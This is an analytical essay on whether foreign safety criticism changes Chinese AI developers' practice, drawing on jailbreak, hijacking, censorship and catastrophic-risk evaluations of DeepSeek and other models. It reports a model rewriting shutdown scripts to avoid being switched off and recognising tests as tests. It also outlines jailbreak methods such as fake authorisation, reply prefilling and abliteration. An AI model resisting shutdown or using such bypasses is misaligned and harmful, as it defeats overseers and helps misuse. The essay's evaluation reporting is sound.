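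Customers notice weak safeguards much less, and DeepSeek made less progress on them. FAR.AI published its *Security Stress Test* of V4 Pro ten days after CAISI's results. Without a jailbreak, the model refused all of the researchers' harmful requests, which concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The jailbreaks worked in every area, succeeded at least 98% of the time and took little skill to use. The jailbroken model remained almost as capable as usual in biology, chemistry and programming.

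R1-70b had also refused nearly all direct requests in FAR.AI's 2025 test, so V4 Pro's perfect score on them isn't clear evidence of progress. FAR.AI reported no results for American models alongside V4 Pro's, so the test doesn't show how V4 Pro compares with them.

The FAR.AI result most relevant to whether DeepSeek responds to criticism is that an old jailbreak still worked on its next major release, V4 Pro. Someone had posted the jailbreak on social media for the previous model, V3.2, so DeepSeek could have found it and trained V4 Pro to resist it. The results don't show whether DeepSeek didn't know about the weakness, didn't consider it worth fixing, or tried to fix it and failed.

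FAR.AI used DeepSeek's official API, so any filters on it failed to stop these attacks. This weakens the objection that CAISI treated DeepSeek unfairly by testing bare model weights, but doesn't remove it, because FAR.AI tested a newer model and DeepSeek's consumer app may have filters that its API lacks.

Holistic AI, a commercial tester, had rated DeepSeek much more favourably. TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge* reports that the company gave DeepSeek V3.2 Exp, an experimental version of V3.2, 87% for resistance to jailbreaks. If that means 87% of jailbreak prompts failed, the score can be accurate and the model still poorly protected, because an attacker needs only one prompt that works and can then share it.

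Holistic AI's results also varied greatly among Chinese developers, so DeepSeek's results are a poor guide to Chinese models in general. MiniMax's M2 scored 100%, the same as Anthropic's Claude, while Moonshot's Kimi K2 scored 42% and one of Alibaba's Qwen models scored 32%.

### A Chinese model that did better

CAISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in the summer of 2026, and this time its evaluation covered safeguards. It set up simulated workspaces in which attackers tried to hijack an agent through emails, calendar entries and documents. The testers picked the most effective of 31 publicly available attacks for each model and situation, and none hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to search for new attacks. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones.

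CAISI also sent the model 30 clearly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. The test is small, so each request changes the score by more than three percentage points.

GLM-5.2 was much more willing to help when the request didn't mention a crime. CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved turning a known software flaw into a working attack, and it never refused. Security researchers do this work legitimately, so refusing would not always have been right. On sensitive biological questions, where a mistake could matter more, GLM-5.2 answered less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

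CAISI ran GLM-5.2 as bare weights, without the kind of filters the American models had. A Chinese model can evidently do fairly well without them, so their absence doesn't fully explain DeepSeek R1-0528's 94% in 2025. However, the two tests used different requests and jailbreaks, so the size of the difference between GLM-5.2 and R1-0528 is unknown.

Users can still remove GLM-5.2's refusals, as with any open-weight model. CAISI cited abliteration, which edits the weights to suppress refusals, as a reason to treat its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

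For this reason, Murphy and colleagues had recommended judging such models by their abilities. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute jointly evaluated Kimi K3, focusing on its ability to carry out cyber tasks. Moonshot had released the model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July.

### The AI Safety Index

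The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, grades companies instead of individual models. For its AI Safety Index, it collects evidence on more than 30 indicators from public documents, benchmark results and a survey of the companies. The indicators fall into six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Existential safety covers a company's plans for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Outside experts grade each company from A to F in each area, and the institute averages their grades.

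| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C− | C |
| xAI | D | D |
| Meta | D | D |
| Z.ai | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | D− |

Chinese companies received their worst grades in the July 2025 edition, in which both of those covered failed. The institute cautioned readers about these grades, explaining that the index rewards self-governance and information sharing, which are less prominent in Chinese corporate culture, and that Chinese companies have less need to regulate themselves because China already regulates AI.

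The caveat matters because the index gives marks for publishing a safety framework, a document in which a company sets out the dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. American companies began publishing these frameworks when no American law required them to. A Chinese company that meets a legal duty but publishes no framework loses marks, even if the duty protects the public just as well. Whether the duty does so depends on the risk. Chinese rules on labelling AI-generated content, for instance, do nothing to stop a model from helping with a biological weapon.

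In December 2025 the institute gave more weight to Chinese law. It noted that the law's requirements to label AI-generated content and report incidents could give Chinese companies a stronger baseline than Western companies on some indicators. Z.ai and DeepSeek both rose to a D, the same grade as xAI and Meta.

It is hard to tell how much of this rise in DeepSeek's grade came from better conduct, because the institute had also changed its indicators and enlarged its panel. Between the two editions, CAISI published the strongest evidence of DeepSeek's weak safeguards, the 94% figure for its most secure model.

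Z.ai answered the survey for the December edition, but DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta did not. When a company doesn't answer, the panel has only its public documents to grade, so the company may lose marks for precautions it takes but has never described.

### Counting published safety tests

SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, counted how often Chinese companies publish safety results for their models. It reviewed 857 models that nine companies, including Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) relays the findings from Reuters.

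SemiAnalysis found a published safety result it could match to a specific model for 31 of 857 models (3.6%). The result was available at or before launch for only nine models (1.1%). SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 models. For the remaining 13, it evidently found some disclosure but no result it could match to the model.

These percentages may make the companies' record look somewhat worse than it is. Nine companies released an average of 95 models each, so the total must include many small or specialised versions. A company that published thorough tests of its main model and then released 20 minor variants with no published tests would score less than 5%. The count also goes back to 2021, before ChatGPT existed. A similar count for American companies would show how unusual the Chinese figure is.

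China Economic Review points out that companies could also have tested models without publishing the results. DeepSeek, for example, reportedly evaluated its most serious risks without announcing it.

Even when Chinese companies publish information, it may not be where Western readers expect it. American laboratories usually release a new model with a "system card", a document that describes the model's abilities, risks and test results. For its December 2025 report on DeepSeek, Stanford CRFM had to use a supplement to a paper in *Nature* and a disclosure page on DeepSeek's website to establish where the company got its training data.

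DeepSeek was fairly candid about its training data. It acknowledged that some of the web pages it collected contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, but said it had not deliberately included such material in the last phase of V3's initial training. Stanford CRFM accepted that this clarified how DeepSeek obtained its data, but criticised the company for not separating pages it had collected itself from existing public datasets. The disclosure is relevant to disputes about copying, but not to whether the model will help someone write ransomware.

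Disclosure scores therefore partly measure familiarity with Western reporting habits. Disclosure and safety can also diverge. CAISI noted that Z.ai had published no results on agent security or safeguards for GLM-5.2, yet the model resisted hijacking and jailbreaks better than the other Chinese open-weight models in CAISI's test.

Publishing safety tests matters because outsiders can't check tests they don't know about. Timing is crucial for open-weight models because developers can't recall them after release. SemiAnalysis's finding that nine models had results at launch is therefore more worrying than its 3.6% figure, even if many of the other 848 models were too minor to need much testing.

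A developer can raise its disclosure score without making its model safer. If DeepSeek had found the weaknesses that FAR.AI found in V4 Pro and published them on release day, its score would have risen, but the old jailbreak would have worked just as well.

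## Data security, censorship and catastrophic risk as separate complaints

When CAISI published its DeepSeek results in September 2025, Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) included a reaction calling Chinese models "easier to subvert" and, in the same sentence, more likely to push Communist Party narratives. Critics often add that DeepSeek sends its users' data to China. These complaints involve different harms to different people, so a company can fix one without improving the others, or even while making them worse.

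### Data security

The data security complaint is about risks to DeepSeek's own users and to the employers whose documents they paste into the chatbot. Criminals could steal what users enter, or the Chinese authorities could demand it.

In January 2025 the cloud security company Wiz examined about 30 of DeepSeek's web addresses and within minutes found a database with no password, reachable through two unusual open ports. It held more than a million log entries dating back to 6 January, including users' chats in plain text and secret keys to DeepSeek's systems. Anyone who found the database could have taken full control of it and might have been able to copy other files from the server. Wiz did not try the more intrusive steps.

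DeepSeek closed the database promptly after Wiz reported it. Nobody has found a clear sign of abuse, although CPO Magazine points out that a standard scan could find the database, so others may have found it before Wiz. A foreign critic clearly got DeepSeek to fix a problem here, but this was about the easiest case possible, since the fix was simple and the company's own secrets were exposed too.

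DeepSeek deliberately stores user data in China and says so openly. According to the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025), that data includes everything users type or upload, along with information about their location, devices and networks. The commissioner, Meike Kamp, objected that Chinese authorities have extensive rights to such data and that users have no effective legal remedy in China. Her notice shows that those authorities could read German users' chats, but cites no case of them doing so.

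Italy's regulator, the Garante, was the quickest to act. Its *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) records that it sent DeepSeek questions on 28 January. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that it had removed its app from Italian app stores, and that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, did not apply. The Garante found that the law did apply because the website still worked in Italy and registered users could still log in. It held that storing the data in China breached the law's security requirements, that the privacy policy gave no specific legal basis for each use of data, and that DeepSeek had not appointed a representative in the EU as required. It ordered DeepSeek to limit its processing of the data of people in Italy, definitively and with immediate effect.

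The order was hard to enforce. Italian law requires internet providers to block illegal betting sites, but Il Sole 24 Ore explains that the law had no such rule for privacy, so the Garante had to seek help from the communications regulator or Parliament.

Regulators in Belgium, France, Germany, Ireland and the Netherlands also sent DeepSeek questions, according to a CSIS analysis (Caroli, 2025). In May 2025 the Berlin commissioner asked DeepSeek to withdraw its app from German app stores, stop the data transfers or meet the legal conditions for them. DeepSeek did none of these, so in June the commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content. This obliged them to review the report but not to remove the app. The legal scholar Theodore Christakis considers the commissioner's report an overreach and doubts the GDPR claim behind it, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's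 summary of his article.

In October 2026 the French technology site Begeek was still warning readers that DeepSeek could store their conversations, files, photos and voice data in China. Nearly two years of complaints had reduced DeepSeek's distribution in Europe but had not changed where it keeps the data.

DeepSeek could meet the complaint by keeping European data in Europe, out of reach of its Chinese staff and the Chinese authorities. Users can also avoid the problem by running the model outside DeepSeek's service. Caroli wrote that "R1's privacy policy" broke the GDPR, and expected a European restriction to cover Microsoft too, which offers R1 on its own cloud. But that policy belongs to DeepSeek's service, not to the model, and Microsoft has its own duties under the GDPR.

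### Political censorship

Censorship harms users who get no answer or a slanted one. It also harms the people left out of the answers and hides events. For *Controlling information in the age of AI*, the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF) asked three leading Chinese chatbots about Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate who died in detention in 2017. None gave any information about him.

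Chinese regulators require AI models to reflect "socialist values" before the public can use them, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. A foreign critic who asks DeepSeek to drop political censorship from its Chinese service is therefore asking it to break the law.

CAISI measured slant by asking the models politically sensitive questions and counting the inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives in their answers. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many as the American ones. The rates are fairly low, at least in English. Ticong reports that DeepSeek's V3.1 repeated such narratives in 5% of its answers in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2–3% for the American models. The questions were chosen to be sensitive, so someone using the model for ordinary work would see far fewer. CAISI also counted only one government's narratives,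 so the test can't show that American models are free of slant in general.

CAISI's December 2025 report on Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking used a larger set of questions, so its scores can't be compared with the earlier ones. The scores show the average share of party talking points that a model's answers agreed with. Kimi scored about 26% in Chinese, roughly the same as DeepSeek R1-0528, but only 7% in English and close to zero in Spanish and Arabic. This mostly affects people who ask in Chinese, including many in Taiwan and in Chinese communities abroad.

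Several research teams traced much of the censorship to the weights. *R1dacted* (2025) collected 10,030 prompts that R1 censored and tested them on DeepSeek's V3, which censored about 13% of them. Because the set included only prompts that R1 censored, V3 was almost certain to censor fewer, so the gap exaggerates the difference between the two models.

R1's reasoning on sensitive topics often stops as soon as it starts. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) call this "thought suppression" in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*. They found it in R1-70b, which is based on Meta's Llama, so DeepSeek's additional training is the likely cause. They could get around it by writing the opening words of the model's reasoning and letting the model continue.

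In other cases R1 reasons about the topic but leaves the sensitive part out of its answer. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) counted the words related to the question in R1's reasoning and in its answers for 99 frequently censored topics. The reasoning contained more of them for nearly every topic. Reasoning is often longer than the answer, which could explain some of the difference.

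*Steering the CensorShip* (2025) tested small R1 models that DeepSeek had built on Alibaba's Qwen and found that they refused politically sensitive prompts more often than harmful ones. The paper infers that DeepSeek gave restricting political content priority over safety. That is plausible, but some of the political refusals may have come from the Qwen models.

Because the weights are open, a host or user can remove much of this political censorship by retraining or editing them. The same access makes protection against misuse harder to keep, since people can also remove refusals of harmful requests, as FAR.AI did.

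### Catastrophic risk

The victims of a biological attack or a large cyberattack may never have used DeepSeek or agreed to its terms. The harm depends on both the model's abilities and how easily it complies with harmful requests.

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) covers both cyber and biological risks. DeepSeek commissioned the assessment from Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, but had no say over the findings. The model, an August 2026 version of V4 Pro, could help a user find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology tests and might help someone who was stuck on a laboratory procedure. In every area, its dangerous abilities were below those of the best open-weight and closed models.

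Loss of control is a different danger because it needs no malicious user. In Concordia AI's tests, the model sometimes rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off. It did so in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. The model often recognised shutdown tests as tests, so neither figure reliably predicts its behaviour in real use.

Guardrails also made a large difference to misuse. Jailbreaks that adapted to the model's answers lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails raised its scores under attack by 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology. But a criminal who downloads the weights will not install guardrails. To limit misuse by that user, DeepSeek has to act before release, by making refusals harder to remove, keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data or withholding the weights.

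### How the setting changes each complaint

The table shows which complaints remain in each of the three ways of using a DeepSeek model.

| Complaint | DeepSeek's app | American host | Own machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek holds the user's data in China | Remains | Disappears, but the host may keep the data | Disappears |
| Political refusals and slant | Remain, in the weights and any filters | Remain in the weights unless the host retrains the model | Remain in the weights unless the user retrains the model |
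| Help with mass harm, and loss of control | Remain, though DeepSeek can add guardrails | Remain, and guardrails are up to the host | Remain, and the user can remove even the trained refusals |

A law firm worried about confidential documents has good reason to run the model on its own machines instead of using the app. That does nothing to protect the public from an attacker, who would also run the model locally for privacy.

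Agent hijacking falls into more than one of the table's categories. An attacker who hijacks an email agent can steal the user's login details, which is a data security harm, but the weakness is in the model, so it remains wherever the model runs. INSAIT, a research institute at Sofia University, and the Swiss company LatticeFlow tested two small R1 models. These were easier to divert from their task than the Llama and Qwen models that DeepSeek had built them on, and they ranked last on cybersecurity among all the models tested. They were better than the Llama and Qwen models at avoiding toxic text, so a test for toxic text alone would have suggested that DeepSeek had made the models safer.

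### What "safe" means in DeepSeek-R1-Safe

In September 2025, Huawei and Zhejiang University released DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a version of R1 that they retrained on 1,000 Huawei Ascend chips. DeepSeek apparently was not involved. According to The Standard, Huawei said the model was "nearly 100 percent successful" against common harmful content, in which it included toxic speech, incitement to illegal activities and politically sensitive content.

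A Western safety researcher would count a refusal to help with a crime as a success and a refusal to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre as a failure. Huawei counted both as successes, so readers can't tell from its figure how much of the improvement was protection against crime and how much was censorship.

The model's success rate fell to 40% when testers disguised their requests through role-play or coded text. Huawei also reported an overall score of 83%, which it said was 8 to 15% better than the original R1 and a large Qwen model. If the overall score is a weighted average of the scores for disguised and undisguised requests, undisguised requests made up a little over 70% of the weight, and a test with more disguised requests would have given the same model a lower score.

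Two writers for TechRepublic described R1-Safe very differently. In *Huawei Unveils ‘Safe’ DeepSeek Model to Meet China’s AI Content Rules*, Jackson (2025) explained that the model was safe by the Chinese government's standards. Ticong, at the end of an article on CAISI's findings, mentioned only Huawei's claims that the model blocked nearly all common threats and resisted jailbreaks better. A reader of the second article could easily think R1-Safe answered CAISI's criticism. It may have partly done so on jailbreaks, but it made the censorship problem worse.

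Chinese adds to the confusion by using one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. DeepSeek's own risk policy of December 2026 is more specific. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, it covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. This is close to what Western safety organisations mean by catastrophic risk. The complaints could overlap on manipulation, which 刘 describes as including the use of persuasion or deception to change people's beliefs on a large scale. A critic could argue that state propaganda fits that description.

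### Whether to make the complaints together

A government or company deciding whether to use DeepSeek has to consider all of these problems. Hodge (2026), in *Fears grow over companies’ use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI*, reports that regulators worry companies are taking on such risks without realising it, sometimes through open-source software that relies on Chinese models. A compliance officer who is satisfied that a model's data stays in Europe still needs to ask about hijacking before approving it.

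The complaints about data security and censorship both arise from Chinese law, which gives the authorities access to DeepSeek's data and requires the company to censor its models. A critic of those laws can reasonably raise both complaints together. Weak protection against misuse has no such connection with China, since Meta's Llama did almost as badly as R1 in Cisco's test.

The problems do not reliably occur together, so a single "safety" score would hide differences between them. R1-0528 was the most secure of the DeepSeek models in CAISI's 2025 evaluation, but it was also the most heavily censored Chinese model CAISI had tested by December of that year.

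Combining these complaints into a general charge that a company's models are dangerous and Chinese also makes it unclear what the company should fix. DeepSeek could satisfy the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, without changing its models' weights. It could also train a model that refuses every request for help making a weapon while still storing every chat in China.

Treating these complaints as one also makes test results easier to dismiss. When the US government barred DeepSeek from federal agencies' systems in October 2026, China's foreign ministry accused it of politicising technology, according to the German consultancy ctsd's *Deepseek-Verbot* (2026). The consultancy found the protest hard to take seriously because Beijing blocks ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, but noted that the reported reasons for the ban concerned data and geopolitics, and that nobody had named a specific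 technical flaw as the trigger. The ministry's reply would be much weaker against a jailbreak result that Chinese testers could reproduce.

It is better to measure each problem separately and combine the results only when deciding whether to use a model. CAISI's 2025 evaluation reported separate scores, but its summary presented security shortcomings and censorship together as risks to national security, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick used the combined findings to argue against relying on foreign AI. CAISI's next report, on Kimi K2 Thinking, scored the model's censorship in four languages but gave no jailbreak results. It therefore assessed in detail a behavior that Chinese law limits Moonshot's freedom to change, but gave the company nothing it could use to strengthen the model's refusals.

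## What has to happen for foreign criticism to change a Chinese developer's practice

Foreign criticism can directly change a Chinese developer's practice only if it reaches the people who decide how models are trained and released. They have to understand the criticism, believe that the critic is acting in good faith, and be able to act on it. Ignoring it also has to have negative consequences for them. If any of these conditions isn't met, the developer will probably change nothing, even if the criticism is correct.

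The old jailbreak that still worked on DeepSeek's V4 Pro could have survived for several reasons, including that the company didn't know about it, didn't care about it, or couldn't fix it. A critic could have addressed only the first of these by emailing DeepSeek.

### The language barrier

Chinese AI engineers can usually read what Western critics write. Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, points out in *Chinese AI* that Chinese companies present their methods at international conferences, generally in English. Engineers who can describe their work in English can also read English papers about jailbreaks.

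Less technical criticism reaches Chinese engineers too. After Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote an essay about DeepSeek and export controls, a Chinese AI engineer replied in Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible*. The engineer summarised Amodei's questions, then argued that the debate was really about technological sovereignty and economic power. This is only one reader, but the reply shows that someone can understand foreign criticism and still see it as part of a power struggle.

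The barrier is higher in the other direction, because few Western critics read Chinese policy documents or the Chinese press. They can therefore miss promises that would help their case. In December 2024, DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed a domestic pledge, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. According to the Carnegie Endowment commentary, the companies promised to test their models for severe threats by attacking them, to be open about what the models can and can't do, and to set up internal security structures. The wording closely resembles that of the commitments companies made at the Seoul AI summit earlier that year. Western testers who found weaknesses in R1 a month later could have quoted DeepSeek's own promise, which is harder to dismiss than a foreign standard.

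Different vocabulary also hides some Chinese AI research from Western readers. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who argues that many in the West underestimate China's progress on self-improving AI, partly because Chinese researchers use different terms for it.

Some organisations are trying to close the gap. China published its AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 in both Chinese and English in September 2026. The Future of Life Institute gave the seven graders for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), one of whom works in Beijing, a summary of the relevant Chinese rules. But the institute's advice to Chinese companies was still generic. It told DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba in identical words to publish a safety framework and to move beyond "passive deference to regulation", and DeepSeek's engineers could not have learned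 anything about their own models from this advice.

DeepSeek's leadership seems to understand at least some of the risks. Thorbecke mentions a recent paper, co-authored by Liang Wenfeng, that describes the behaviour of AI agents as potentially "untrustworthy". Others in the Chinese industry understand the warnings but doubt that they apply yet. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks that American companies were debating, and suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up to feel them.

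### Criticism from a rival government

DeepSeek has obvious reasons to distrust CAISI. MeriTalk quotes Commerce Secretary Lutnick introducing CAISI's 2025 results as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". CAISI's announcement listed DeepSeek's contribution to a rapid rise in worldwide use of Chinese models among its headline findings. A DeepSeek employee could reasonably conclude that the US government objected to the company's success as much as to its weak refusals.

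Bayes' rule shows how much such a suspicion should matter. After seeing a bad report, a reader's odds that the model is unusually weak are

odds before the report × P(bad report if the model is weak) / P(bad report if it is not).

If the reader thinks a rival government would publish an unfavorable report whether or not the model was unsafe, the report will barely change the reader's mind. A critic can make its reports more convincing by also publishing results that don't suit its side. CAISI did this when it reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 seemed to resist attacks better than other Chinese open-weight models. The Future of Life Institute did it in July 2026 when it failed xAI and the French company Mistral along with DeepSeek, and called poor safety a global problem rather than a regional one.

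Some criticism deserves to be discounted. CSIS wrote in early 2025 that a Communist Party imperative to build competitive models quickly appeared to drive China's approach, and that DeepSeek had sacrificed security to the party's desire for speed and influence. At the time, DeepSeek was a hedge fund's offshoot with no outside investors, and a jailbreak test can't reveal a developer's motives. If people at DeepSeek know that a critic is wrong about their motives, they have less reason to trust that critic about anything else.

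Chinese officials can react with hostility to foreign criticism before examining the evidence. In September 2026, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation on an industrial scale. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said she had not read the reports but urged the US not to make unfounded accusations (Global Times, *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China*, 2026). The same day, the commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and further evidence of American "technological hegemony" (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). This dispute was about copying, but a safety finding from the same agencies would probably get a similar reception.

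Some writers outside mainland China also distrust these critics. In *The paradox that is free and open technology from ‘autocratic’ China*, the Hong Kong columnist Lo treats Amodei's remarks about DeepSeek as part of an American backlash. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford, who makes open models, accuses the US government of turning open science into a "security scare". He points out that CAISI's 2025 report contained no evidence of backdoors or malicious code in DeepSeek's models. That is a fair reply to claims of backdoors, but it doesn't answer CAISI's jailbreak results.

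If DeepSeek can check a critic's results, it doesn't have to trust the critic. According to *Security Stress Test*, the old jailbreak takes an attacker about 15 minutes, and a second attack, which invents a user with special authorisation, takes about 45. A third takes two and a half hours and involves writing the beginning of the model's reply so that the model seems to have already judged the request safe. All three work through DeepSeek's public API, so a sceptical engineer at the company could test them in an afternoon, which isn't possible with CAISI's private benchmarks.

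### DeepSeek's record of replies

DeepSeek rarely answers journalists' questions about safety. It did not immediately respond to questions about the Cisco test in early 2025. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the company did not immediately respond in October 2026 either, when asked about tests by Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group. DeepSeek also did not answer the Future of Life Institute's survey for either the December 2025 or the July 2026 edition of the index.

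This silence is weak evidence that the company ignores criticism. In November 2026, DeepSeek did not respond to the *South China Morning Post* about an assessment that DeepSeek had paid for (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*). Concordia AI, which carried out the assessment, had agreed a fee in advance that did not depend on the results. A company that didn't care about criticism would be unlikely to pay for an assessment on those terms. American companies also stay quiet at times. When the institute published its December 2025 grades, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta did not immediately comment, and xAI sent what seemed to be an automated reply that read "Legacy media lies" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

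When someone brings DeepSeek a specific problem, it seems to act quickly if the fix is easy and resist if the fix is burdensome. It promptly closed the open database that Wiz had found, and it fixed the leak of its system prompt. It answered the Italian data protection authority within a day, though mainly to deny that EU law applied. It did not meet the Berlin commissioner's demands, which would have required much more of it.

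Nationality doesn't fully explain who answers critics. Five of nine companies, including Z.ai, completed the institute's 2026 survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) lists the four that did not as Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. xAI had answered every earlier survey. Companies that reply also don't necessarily improve. Z.ai's grade fell from D to D− in that edition, while DeepSeek's fell from D to F.

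### What it costs to ignore a critic

DeepSeek's outside investors, who are overwhelmingly Chinese, are unlikely to press it to act on foreign criticism. Its second funding round raised 105.5 billion yuan (about $15.8 billion) from nearly 30 investors, according to 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), citing The Information. State-owned investors supplied about 27% of that money, up from 2% in the first round. They are likely to care more about Beijing's view of a safety problem than about Washington's. DeepSeek also has no large Western staff who might protest or resign.

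Chinese customers don't put much pressure on DeepSeek over foreign safety findings. Beijing blocks ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, so a customer who worries about DeepSeek's safeguards would normally switch to another Chinese model. Thorbecke cites an estimate that China has nearly 1,000 large language models. With so many competitors, a developer that delays a release for safety testing risks losing customers to one that doesn't.

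DeepSeek has more to lose abroad, but its overseas users haven't shown much concern about its models' published weaknesses. Fangcun AI noted that an October 2026 version of V4.1-Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter in the week after its release, five months after FAR.AI published its attacks on V4 Pro. It processed about 33.6 trillion tokens, the units of text that models read and write. Some of these users may have added their own protections.

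American companies face more pressure, and it has had some effect. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute told Fortune (2025) that companies had begun to take its index more seriously, and cited Google's openness about its whistleblower policy as an improvement. Meta, the only American company not to answer the institute's survey in December 2025, answered it in 2026 and rose from sixth place to fourth. Yet the institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models approach dangerous limits. Critics have far more influence over these companies than over DeepSeek, and still can't reliably hold them to their promises.

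### Whether the developer can act

A developer that accepts a criticism may still be unable to do much about it. DeepSeek can fix a weakness in its next model, but not in the copies people have already downloaded. GLM-5.2's apparent resistance to jailbreaks and hijacking suggests that a Chinese open-weight developer can defend against those attacks better than its domestic rivals do, but CAISI judged the model's safeguards and security mixed overall.

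Safety work also needs computing power, which is expensive for DeepSeek. 智东西 reports that the company doubled the target for its second funding round partly because the prices of Nvidia's advanced chips kept rising. Chips used for safety training can't be used at the same time to make the model more capable.

### Why DeepSeek might listen anyway

The best reason to expect DeepSeek to listen is that it wants foreigners to use and respect its work. It published a peer-reviewed article about R1 in *Nature*, and a journal's referees can ask for safety information before they recommend a paper. Few other foreign critics can withhold something the company wants. Engineers who present their work at international conferences may also be embarrassed if an outsider can break their newest model in 15 minutes with an old technique.

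Critics can also cite DeepSeek's own case for openness. In its December 2026 risk policy, the company defended publishing weights partly on the grounds that this lets outsiders inspect how a model behaves, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*. It would be awkward for DeepSeek to make that argument and then ignore what outsiders find.

These motives may still be weak. A developer's reputation depends mostly on what its models can do, and R1 became famous despite its poor safety results.

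### A worked example

The following numbers are invented and only show how the conditions combine. Suppose an American government tester finds a weakness in a Chinese model. There is a probability of 0.8 that the finding reaches the people who decide and that they understand it. If they do, there is a probability of 0.4 that they believe it is made in good faith. If they believe it, there is a probability of 0.3 that ignoring it would cost them enough to matter, and if so, a probability of 0.5 that they can fix the problem. The probability that the finding leads to a fix is then

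0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.048, or about 5%.

Now suppose that a trusted domestic source reports the same weakness. Belief might rise to 0.8, and cost to 0.6 because regulators and customers at home would pay more attention:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.192, or about 19%.

The same finding is now four times as likely to lead to a fix. A perfect translation that raised the first number from 0.8 to 1 would increase the American tester's chance only from 4.8% to 6%. If these guesses are roughly right, critics should worry less about language than about who delivers the message and what happens if the company ignores it.

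Repeating the criticism helps less than it would if each finding had an independent chance of leading to a fix. If the developer either trusts all American testers or trusts none, the probability that at least one finding leads to a fix can't exceed the 40% chance that it trusts them, however many tests they publish. If 20 American findings each had an independent 4.8% chance, that probability would be 1 − 0.952²⁰, or about 63%.

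The model is also too strict about trust. A developer that distrusts a critic can still reproduce the result and fix the problem, so the multiplication underestimates the chance that an easily checked finding will change practice.

### Is the effort worthwhile?

Safety writers who still want to change Chinese developers' practice disagree about the method. Some favour public criticism. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* called it a "big problem" that the company appeared to have released V3.2 without safety testing. In *Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI says that it reports patchable weaknesses to developers and shares unpatched or unpatchable ones with the wider community. Other companies, researchers and policymakers can use this information too, so FAR.AI's argument for publishing doesn't depend on DeepSeek listening.

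Others think direct contact is more likely to work. Scott Singer wrote for the Carnegie Endowment that the similarity between the Chinese and Seoul commitments could give companies a basis for agreeing on common practices. Thorbecke wants companies and researchers to exchange safety information directly, because official hotlines only help after something has gone wrong, and Beijing declined a Pentagon call during the 2023 spy balloon crisis. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, told Labenz that his organisation works directly with leading AI companies on their safety frameworks.

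Accounts of the sceptics' view come mostly from people who reject it. Tse, in *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, attacks the belief in American policy and technology circles that China doesn't care about AI safety. Labenz heard similar assumptions at a conference in Berkeley, including from technical staff at leading AI developers, and doubts they are true. Neither names a sceptic, so the sceptics may have better reasons than these accounts suggest. If they were right that Chinese developers don't care about safety, even fair, perfectly translated criticism would achieve little.

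A stronger argument against the effort is that safety researchers have limited time, which they could spend on companies that answer surveys and employ people who share their concerns. This is a serious objection to long projects, such as spending years building relationships with a company that may never reply, but a poor objection to testing a model and publishing the results. Cisco's assessment of R1 cost less than $50, and FAR.AI's slowest attack took two and a half hours. Even a 5% chance of fixing a widely used model is probably worth that much money and time.

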